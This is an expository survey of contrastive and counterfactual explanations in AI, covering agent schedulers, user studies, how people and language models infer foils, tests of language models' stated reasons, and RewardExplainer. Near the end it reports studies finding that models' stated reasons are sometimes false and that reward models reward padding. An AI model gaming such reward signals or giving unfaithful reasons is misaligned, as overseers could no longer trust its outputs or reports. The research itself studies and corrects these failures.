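The difference between the two kinds of explanation is easier to see when a program chooses actions instead of classifying things. Suppose a program plans the fastest route for a van from a depot to a hospital across a river. All three possible routes begin with the same road to a roundabout.

| Route | Depot to roundabout | Roundabout to far bank | Far bank to hospital | Total |
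|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 5 | 9 | 6 | 20 |
| Ring road | 5 | 12 | 5 | 22 |
| Tunnel | 5 | 7 | 14 | 26 |

The program chooses the bridge, and the driver asks, "Why the bridge rather than the tunnel?" To answer, we compare the two routes to the end, keeping the map, the traffic and the program's goal the same. The tunnel route would have taken six minutes longer, because the tunnel gets the van across two minutes sooner but the roads beyond it take eight minutes more. The stretch to the roundabout doesn't affect the difference because both routes include it.

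This answer contains a counterfactual conditional, "If the van had taken the tunnel, it would have arrived six minutes later," but the foil is in the if-clause. A counterfactual explanation puts the foil in the main clause, as the result of some change in the circumstances. Such an explanation might be, "If the roads beyond the tunnel had taken less than eight minutes, the program would have chosen it." This would help the driver predict when the program will pick the tunnel, but it answers the question less directly.

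If no target route is specified, the counterfactual answer can leave out the tunnel. The smallest change that alters the route is a delay of just over two minutes on the bridge, and the van would then take the ring road rather than the tunnel.

Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, built a program that explains agents' decisions by exploring the alternatives. The agents are programs that choose actions to reach a goal while following policies, with a penalty for each policy they break. The introductory example is a vehicle that drove down road A. If it had not, its journey might have taken longer, so it took road A to save time. The main example is an agent that writes a hospital's monthly schedule. Two general policies require it to staff every shift fully and to give each nurse two consecutive days off a week, and another eighteen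 cover individual nurses' preferences. The penalty is 5 points plus the number of missing nurses for understaffing a shift, and 3 points for breaking any other policy.

A user picks a question from a template, and the explanation program turns it into a constraint on the schedule. To explain why a nurse called Zelda had 3 February off, the program forbids that day off and runs the scheduler again. The new schedule receives a 3-point penalty because Zelda wants her first day off each week to be a Saturday, and 3 February was a Saturday. The program reports this as the reason. To explain why another nurse, Howard, did not have the day shift on 8 February, it forces the scheduler to give him that shift. A third nurse, Yanni, then has to work nights although she prefers days, which also adds a 3-point penalty.

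In both cases the policies and preferences stay the same, and the user's question changes only what the schedule may contain. Howard's case also shows why changing the circumstances can be a poor substitute. He has no preferences, so if Yanni had none either, the scheduler could give Howard the day shift, but nothing would favor that choice. The counterfactual explanation could show only that he *might* have had it.

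Howard's question specifies the shift he did not get as the foil, but Zelda's specifies no foil, so the program uses anything other than a day off. Merhout and Inclezan likewise interpret the question about road A as a contrast with not taking road A. In the van example, if the foil were "not the bridge", the alternative would be the ring road, and the driver would hear about a two-minute delay instead of the six minutes that the tunnel would have added.

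The explanation about Howard also overstates what the program established. According to the explanation, every schedule giving him the day shift would violate policies, but the scheduler could not finish searching those schedules. The program stopped after five seconds without a new schedule and used the last one it had found. The explanation includes a note that other schedules might violate *different* policies, but since the search was incomplete, there might be one that violates none.

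Merhout and Inclezan showed both explanations to 12 people. Nine said that each explanation made sense without rereading. Eight thought the one about Zelda contained the right amount of information. Seven thought the same of the one about Howard, and the other five wanted more. A survey this small can show only that the explanations are understandable, and the participants saw no counterfactual explanation for comparison.

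*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) deals with agents that act on beliefs, desires and intentions. Such an agent works through a tree of goals, each of which leads to steps to carry out or options to choose between. An explanation of an action can cite the conditions that held at the time and how the agent valued one option over another. The paper treats a contrastive question as "in effect a *filter*" on these explanations. Asking "Why X and not F?" narrows what the answer has to contain without requiring any change to the agent's beliefs or values.

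People often leave F unspoken, so the work also has to define which foils are valid. It uses Grice's rules of conversation, which Hilton had applied to explanations in psychology. Someone who asks about action X implies that it was the first action they did not expect, because otherwise they would have asked about an earlier one. The driver who asks about the bridge presumably expected the drive to the roundabout, so a sensible foil is something the van could have done from there, such as entering the tunnel, rather than staying at the depot.

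### A different "counterfactual" in causal inference

The confusion State and colleagues wanted to avoid comes from causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of treatments and policies. Suppose the lender offers a budgeting course and wants to know whether it helps borrowers keep up with their payments. Nora takes the course and misses one payment the following year. Her counterfactual outcome is the number of payments she would have missed that year without the course.

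Nobody can observe that number, since Nora cannot both take the course and not take it. In 1974 the statistician Donald Rubin defined the effect of a treatment as the difference between the outcomes with and without it. For one person this is y − ỹ, where y is the observed outcome and ỹ the counterfactual one. Because ỹ is always missing, researchers usually estimate an average over many people, such as E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where Y(1) and Y(0) are the outcomes with and without the treatment and E is the average.

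In *From What Ifs to Insights*, Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025) distinguish causal inference from counterfactual explanation in explainable AI by which half of a counterfactual conditional researchers are trying to find. Causal inference starts from a chosen if-part, such as no course, and estimates the then-part. Counterfactual explanation starts from the then-part, such as a referral, and searches for an if-part that leads to it. In their recruitment example, a researcher in causal inference asks whether race affects the chance of getting an interview. A counterfactual explanation for one applicant is that the program would have invited her if her CV had mentioned Python and AI.

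The word "counterfactual" can thus refer to several things in Nora's story.

| Usage | What "counterfactual" refers to | Nora's example |
|---|---|---|
| Miller's rule | The hypothetical case without the cause | Nora with fewer than three missed payments |
| Authors whom Miller corrected | The foil | Her referral |
| Wachter and colleagues | An altered input that gets a different output | Her application with £10,000 in savings |
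| Causal inference | The outcome under another treatment | The payments she would have missed without the course |

A foil and a counterfactual outcome in causal inference both involve an alternative to what happened, but only the foil has to differ from the fact. The counterfactual outcome may be the same as the actual one. If Nora would have missed one payment even without the course, the course had no effect on her, which is a valid finding. A questioner also chooses the foil and already knows what it is, while the statistician has to estimate the counterfactual outcome.

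The fields also differ in what they describe. Causal inference is about what affects people's payments, while a counterfactual explanation describes how a classifier responds to its inputs, and the classifier may have learned correlations that are not causes. If Nora's aunt put £8,000 in her account for a week, the program would refer her, but she would be no better able to repay a loan. Shmueli and colleagues warn that such explanations can lead people to make changes that have no real effect. Sokol and Flach similarly advise against treating counterfactuals as causal insights unless a causal model produced them, and see them instead as descriptions of a classifier's decision boundary.

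Renaming the explanations "contrastive" does not remove this risk, because the advice about savings is just as easy to misread under that name. Shmueli and colleagues keep the word "counterfactual" and specify which half of the conditional researchers in each field look for. That seems better, since it prevents the confusion with statistics without giving Lipton's term a new meaning.

### What a merged term leaves out

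If "contrastive explanation" means the smallest change that alters an output, an explanation can meet the definition without mentioning the outcome the person asked about. For example, Nora can learn how to get a referral when she wanted approval. The definition also excludes the fact that the tunnel would have added six minutes, because that fact compares two outcomes without changing the map or the traffic. A designer who relied on the definition might never think to offer such a comparison.

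Defenders of merging the terms can reply that theories of contrastive explanation were always about counterfactuals. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) says that, according to these theories, causal explanations inevitably appeal to a counterfactual case. Miller quotes Lewis's view that a contrastive question asks for "features that differentiate the actual causal history from its counterfactual alternative". Geibinger and colleagues describe both versions of their contrastive problem as rooted in counterfactual reasoning. The van's six minutes can also be treated as counterfactual, and Merhout and Inclezan call the rerun schedule a counterfactual world.

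This reply is right about the reasoning, at least when the foil is hypothetical. Lipton's comparison of Smith and Jones, by contrast, needed only their two medical histories. But people can use counterfactual reasoning to find an answer that does not itself state a change. For example, "The tunnel takes six minutes longer" does not tell the driver what would make the program choose the tunnel.

Defenders of interchangeable use can also point out that a method with a target class often gives the same answer under either name, and that separate terms make related work harder to find. Stepin and his co-authors had to search for both words. They introduced the umbrella term "contfactual" to group the two kinds of explanation without calling one by the other's name. The word is ugly, but it causes less harm than using "contrastive" for both.

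Merging the two terms can also make the evidence for a method look better than it is. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* describes a common argument in explainable AI that counterfactual models are justified because human explanation is contrastive. Sokol and Flach rely on Miller's survey when they call counterfactuals the gold standard. But the survey found that people ask "Why P rather than Q?", which does not imply that they want to hear the smallest change to an input. This gap in the argument is easy to overlook when one word covers both the question and the method. Defenders of merging could close it only by testing minimal-change explanations on the people who receive them.

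## Tests with people and language models, 2021 to 2026

Miller's survey showed that people ask "Why P rather than Q?", but it did not show that they benefit from an answer in that form. Buçinca and colleagues tested whether they do in an experiment with 628 participants, comparing ordinary explanations of an AI's advice with explanations that contrast the advice with what the person would probably have chosen.

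They worried that people who rely on such advice often get no better at making the decision themselves, even when the explanations contain facts they could learn from. Most systems give what the group calls unilateral explanations, which list the points in favour of the AI's choice. A doctor who had medication B in mind may read good reasons for medication A and still not know why B is worse.

### Learning from a contrast

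Participants read descriptions of fictional people and chose the best of seven exercises for each. Natalie, for example, is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she likes group and indoor activities. The AI recommends pilates. The unilateral explanation covers how strenuous pilates is, both of Natalie's goals and both of her preferences. The contrastive explanation is that many people would choose resistance training, which may build muscle better, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

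To produce the contrasts, the group trained two scoring models, one on an exercise scientist's choices and one on those of laypeople. Each gives exercise y a score for person x by multiplying two lists and adding up the results. The list g(x, y) records how well the exercise suits the person's fitness, goals and preferences, and the list w gives the weight of each point. The fact is the AI's recommendation, and the foil is the exercise that the lay model scores highest apart from that recommendation. The program then calculates

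Δ = wₑ ∘ g(x, y_fact) − wₑ ∘ g(x, y_foil)

where wₑ holds the expert's weights and ∘ multiplies the lists entry by entry. Positive entries favour the AI's choice and negative ones favour the foil. Entries of zero drop out, much as Lipton's Difference Condition leaves out whatever two histories share. A language model, GPT-4, turned the remaining entries into prose.

Each participant answered five questions alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then another five alone. The researchers measured learning by scores on the last five questions, adjusted for scores on the first five.

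| Group | Help with the 14 middle questions | Score on the last five |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | None | 32% |
| Unilateral | The AI's choice and the points in its favour | 39% |
| Predicted foil | The AI's choice contrasted with the likely human choice | 47% |
| Random foil | The AI's choice contrasted with a random exercise | 41% |
| Own choice as foil | The AI's choice contrasted with the participant's own, after they had chosen | 43% |

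People who saw contrasts with a predicted foil learned significantly more than those who saw unilateral explanations (p = 0.02 after correction for multiple tests). The difference was eight percentage points, or less than half a question out of five. The unilateral group did not do significantly better than the group with no AI.

The comparison with the no-AI group needs some caution because the exclusion rules differed. The researchers recruited 800 people and excluded those who answered implausibly fast or very slowly. Among people with AI help, they also excluded those who scored below 20% or kept choosing the same exercise. The no-AI group therefore kept its weakest members, which may make the other groups look better than they otherwise would. This does not affect the comparison between contrastive and unilateral explanations.

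The evidence that the choice of foil matters is weaker. Random-foil explanations also named an alternative and left out what the two exercises had in common, so they are the best check on whether a well-chosen foil adds anything. Explanations using the predicted foil did better, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues note that even a random exercise from their list was usually a reasonable choice for the character. A random treatment for a patient would be much easier to dismiss.

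Participants whose own choices served as the foils did not learn significantly more than the unilateral group, although these foils should have worked best because they were what each person had in mind. One reason may be that participants received a unilateral explanation when they had already chosen the AI's exercise, so they saw fewer contrasts. They also felt less competent and less free in their decisions than people who saw a contrast before choosing.

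While they had help, participants were about equally accurate with predicted-foil explanations (56%) and unilateral ones (58%). Contrasts did not protect them from bad advice, as both groups followed the AI 58% of the time on the four of 14 questions where the researchers had made it give a wrong answer. On those questions, the predicted foil was also wrong and less likely to tempt people, so the explanation gave reasons for choosing one wrong answer over another. An answer to "Why P rather than Q?" can be correct about the difference between P and Q even when neither is a good choice.

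The benefit varied among participants. With predicted foils, those who scored high on a test of open-minded thinking reached 52% on the last five questions, compared with 42% for those who scored low. Across the groups with AI help, learning was unrelated to how competent people felt, so asking them whether they had improved would not have revealed who had. The experiment covered one task and measured learning immediately afterwards, and the researchers do not know whether the gains last.

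This experiment did not include counterfactual explanations, so it can't show whether they would have worked as well. A counterfactual explanation would have changed something about Natalie. For example, it might have said that the AI would have chosen resistance training if she had not wanted to become more flexible. Participants might have learned the same fact about pilates from that. A fair comparison would use the same AI and the same foil for both kinds of explanation, and would test more than learning. Someone learning to choose exercises needs to know how the options differ, but Nora may care more about getting a different decision next time. Testing only one of these abilities could favour one kind of explanation.

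### Which alternative the questioner had in mind

Buçinca's group had to predict the foil because people seldom state one. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, studied how listeners work out which alternative a questioner means. They wrote 15 vignettes, with three versions of each of five short scenarios. In one scenario, Sally opens a window and someone asks why. The questioner might wonder why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, or why she rather than someone else opened it.

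The study had 200 participants in four groups, and each group answered a different question about the same vignettes. Only one group, of 51 people, chose the foil, by picking which of three contrasts the questioner meant. Of the other groups, one judged what could happen next before learning what did happen, another judged which alternative was closest to the actual event, and the third judged what could have happened instead. The researchers then compared how often each group picked each option.

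| Judgment | Correlation with foil choice |
|---|---|
| What could have happened instead | 0.82 |
| What is closest to what happened | 0.62 |
| What could happen next | 0.58 |

The three judgments were correlated, so the researchers also put them into one statistical model. Judgments of what could have happened instead remained by far the best predictor, and closeness did not reliably improve the prediction. In a further analysis of individual choices, closeness predicted the foil better than a random guess among the three options, but what people had expected to happen next predicted it worse than chance.

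Besch and Gerstenberg attribute the difference between the first and last judgments to what people learn from the event. In one version of the scenario, Frank wants cooler air, and the air conditioning would work better than opening a window. Before anyone acts, Frank seems likely to do something about the heat. Once Sally has opened the window, listeners can infer that she was hot too, or that she wanted to do Frank a favour. The natural question is then why she did not turn on the air conditioning.

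This complicates the suggestion that a program can infer the foil from what would normally have happened, because what seemed likely beforehand may no longer be the relevant alternative once people know the outcome. But the study does not establish how listeners infer the foil. "What could have happened instead?" is already close to asking for a foil, so a strong correlation between the two answers is not very surprising. The participants also chose from a fixed list and read the questions as text, without the stress on a word that often indicates the contrast in speech.

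The results are still a problem for methods that pick the nearest alternative by default. The method from Zhu's group looks for the nearest case with a different label, and Dhurandhar's method uses whichever other class its search reaches. Closeness did better than chance in the vignettes, so these defaults may often be right. But the study measured how similar people thought two events were, which may have little to do with the distance a formula computes between two loan applications.

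The nearest change for Nora leads to referral, so such a method would leave out her income even if she had expected approval. Buçinca and her co-authors similarly criticize existing methods for often choosing a foil that is close for the model without checking whether a person would have considered it.

The lender could ask Nora which outcome she expected. Buçinca's participants disliked having the AI criticise a choice they had just made, but a short follow-up question is different. Nora has already asked for an explanation, and choosing between "rather than referred" and "rather than approved" would take her little effort.

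### How language models interpret the same questions

Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same vignettes to four language models. Each model answered every question 50 times and could reply only with the letter of an option. The table shows how often a model's most common foil was also people's most common foil. It also shows how much of the variation in foil choices is explained by judgments of what could have happened instead.

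| Respondent | Vignettes with the same favourite foil as people | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12 of 15 | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 15 | 37% |
| Mistral-7B | 6 of 15 | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 of 15 | 3% |

Random guessing among three options would match people's favourite foil in about five vignettes, so the two smallest models did little or no better than chance. The two larger models often chose the same foil as people, but people's choices fitted their own judgments of what could have happened instead more closely than the models' choices fitted theirs. In the analysis of individual choices, none of the three judgments predicted any model's foils better than a random guess.

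The method may partly explain that last result, because a model can give nearly the same answer all 50 times and the analysis heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. The researchers conclude that the models' choices do not reliably follow from their stated expectations, and that people may need to state the foil when they ask a chatbot why something happened. Newer models may do better, but stating the foil is easy and avoids the problem.

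### Testing a model's reason for rejecting an option

In *Prompting Contrastive Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning Tasks*, Paranjape, Michael and colleagues (2021) had language models contrast possible answers by filling in templates such as "P are … while Q are …". If the question is whether someone ate peanuts or raisins because they were sweeter, a suitable explanation is that peanuts are salty while raisins tend to be sweet. A second model then used the explanations to choose an answer. The researchers called "Why P rather than Q?" a counterfactual question, but their method compared the options without changing the original question.

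A model's contrastive statement can also imply a counterfactual conditional. If a model's stated reason for rejecting an option is that the description lacked a certain fact, we can add the fact and ask again. In the preprint *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026), an independent researcher working alone, ran this test on six small open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

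In one item, Llama-3.1-8B had to decide which of two films had the director who died later. It read six short film profiles and chose *Nootrukku Nooru*. When asked which option it had ruled out, it named *The Hole in the Wall*, because that film's profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi then added a sentence to the profile saying the director had died in 2010, and the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall*.

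The sentence came from another film's profile and was not true of *The Hole in the Wall*. This does not matter for the test, because the model had complained only that the information was missing. A switch might still have nothing to do with the missing information, since adding any sentence could draw attention to the film. Rastogi therefore tried four edits, one at a time:

| | Added to the option the model had rejected | Added to an option it had not mentioned |
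|---|---|---|
| **The missing fact** | The model switched to this option | The model kept its choice |
| **An irrelevant sentence of similar length** | The model kept its choice | The model kept its choice |

The entries show the results for *The Hole in the Wall*. Rastogi also repeated each question unedited. The models always chose their most probable next word, so each should have given the same answer both times, and did in all 1,264 items.

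The tests compare how often the model switches to the rejected option when given the missing fact and when given the irrelevant sentence. Most items don't help with this comparison because both sentences have the same effect. In the first set of tests, the model switched with the missing fact but not with the irrelevant sentence on 25 items, and did the reverse on seven. The odds ratio is 25/7, or 3.57, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.54 to 8.26. The set had about 380 usable items, so the net difference of 18 is roughly one item in 20.

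The next table gives the odds ratios for all three sets, with p-values in brackets. Rastogi corrected the p-values for 12 tests, and results with a corrected p-value below 0.05 count as supported.

| Comparison | Three models, four options | Three other models, four options | First three models, six options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, at the rejected option | 3.57 (0.021) | 1.67 (1.000) | 2.13 (0.149) |
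| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, at the unmentioned option | 2.83 (0.243) | 3.25 (0.245) | 4.40 (0.017) |
| Missing fact, at the rejected or the unmentioned option | 1.89 (0.243) | 0.83 (1.000) | 2.04 (0.035) |
| Irrelevant sentence, at the rejected or the unmentioned option | 2.11 (0.349) | 1.22 (1.000) | 4.00 (0.0008) |

The result of 3.57 supports the idea that the models' stated reasons had some influence, and it holds when any one model is removed. But neither of the other sets confirmed it. Rastogi designed the study mainly to detect an effect of the missing fact at the unmentioned option in the first set, and that comparison did not detect one. The same comparison did detect an effect with six options, but only because of one model, Mistral-7B.

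The strongest result was that, with six options, an irrelevant sentence in an option's profile drew a model to that option more often when it was the rejected option than when it was the unmentioned one. This effect had nothing to do with the models' reasons. Rastogi suggests that the rejected option is usually the runner-up, so a small change may be enough to put it first. Before any edit, the models gave the rejected option about twice the probability of the unmentioned one. Rastogi also looked only at items where the two started with similar probabilities, but there were too few to settle the question, and nearly all came from Llama.

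This makes a simpler version of the test hard to interpret. If an experimenter had only added the missing fact to the rejected option, every switch would have looked like evidence for the stated reason, even though an irrelevant sentence would also have caused some of them. Comparing the two sentences at the same option avoids this problem, but the irrelevant sentences also read less naturally in their new profiles. Among the third of items where the two sentences were closest in naturalness, the odds ratio for the supported result fell to 2.00 and was no longer significant.

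A model's failure to switch is just as hard to interpret. The rejected option may lack the fact the model named and also have other faults, just as Nora once had both a court judgment and too many missed payments. The model's reason might therefore correctly distinguish the option it chose from the one it rejected, even if adding the missing fact doesn't change its choice.

Some of the stated reasons were false. In an earlier pilot, about 32% of the specific complaints concerned information that the profile did contain. Such explanations can be rejected by reading the profile, without an experiment. The models offered a contrast in about 21% of items without a prompt, compared with 73% when Rastogi asked directly, so the results concern reasons that he had requested.

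Rastogi's first program for reading the models' answers recorded the rejected option as the choice in 17% of the responses he could check, because a reply could open with the chosen option and then discuss the rejected one. With that error, six comparisons would have counted as supported instead of four. He corrected it, but he does not claim to know whether any stated reason caused the original decision. The six models come from only about three independent families, and the findings may not apply to larger models or to other kinds of question.

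Other researchers have tested whether explanations help people predict what a model will do in altered cases. Rastogi reports that Chen and others used a language model to write the altered cases, asked people to predict the model's new answers from its explanations, and found that the predictions were often wrong. A later study reached a different conclusion.

### Adding and removing what separates two responses

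*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses similar edits to explain reward models, which score a language model's responses during its training. A reward model usually outputs a single number, so nobody can tell from the score why one response scored higher than another. The researchers trained a language model, the explainer, to describe the behaviours that might account for the difference.

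The explainer compares two actual responses to the same request, so the question resembles Miller's "Why P but Q?" In its grading instructions, the group calls the higher-scored response the target and the lower-scored one the foil. The lower-scored response is closer to what Miller, following Ylikoski, calls a surrogate, because it actually occurred, whereas a foil in Lipton's sense is an outcome that did not occur. A description gets a low grade if it applies to both responses, as Lipton's Difference Condition would require.

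To find out whether a behaviour really affects the score, the group edits both responses. It adds the behaviour to the lower-scored response yᴸ and removes it from the higher-scored response yᴴ, changing as little else as possible. With r as the score and m as the behaviour, an explanation passes both tests if

r(yᴸ with m) > r(yᴸ) and r(yᴴ without m) < r(yᴴ)

One request was to explain why cattle can fly. The explainer suggested that the reward model gave higher scores to responses that answer the question directly before giving background. When the group added "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the lower-scored response, its score rose from 0.297 to 3.031. Removing the direct answer from the start of the higher-scored response lowered its score from 7.062 to 5.750.

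These two tests correspond closely to Hesslow's two conditions, one for the comparison object and one for the object in question. The group's tests are less strict because the score only has to move in the right direction. The edited response about cattle still scored far below the other response, so the direct answer explains only part of the difference. The tests turn a contrastive claim into two counterfactual claims that anyone with access to the reward model can check.

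The group first trained its explainers on examples written by GPT-4o. It then tested the explainers' suggestions and trained them to prefer those that passed both tests. On 300 new pairs of responses scored by one reward model, 48% of the best explainer's suggestions passed both tests, up from 32% before the second stage of training. The figure was 36% for GPT-4o and 21% for an earlier method, Contrastive Explanations, which chooses from a fixed list of qualities, such as clarity. Despite its name, that method works by altering responses and observing whether the preference changes.

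More than half of even the best explainer's suggestions therefore failed at least one test, although all of them were meant to describe real differences between the responses. A reader can often find a difference by comparing the two responses, but needs an experiment to determine whether it affects the reward model's output.

He and colleagues also used the explanations to correct reward models. They looked for behaviours that raised a response's score without improving the response, such as padding it with extra words. They added these behaviours to responses that people had already judged worse, and trained each reward model to keep preferring the better response. On a test of resistance to such behaviours, one reward model improved from 70.2% to 77.8%, compared with 74.8% after training on the same amount of ordinary data.
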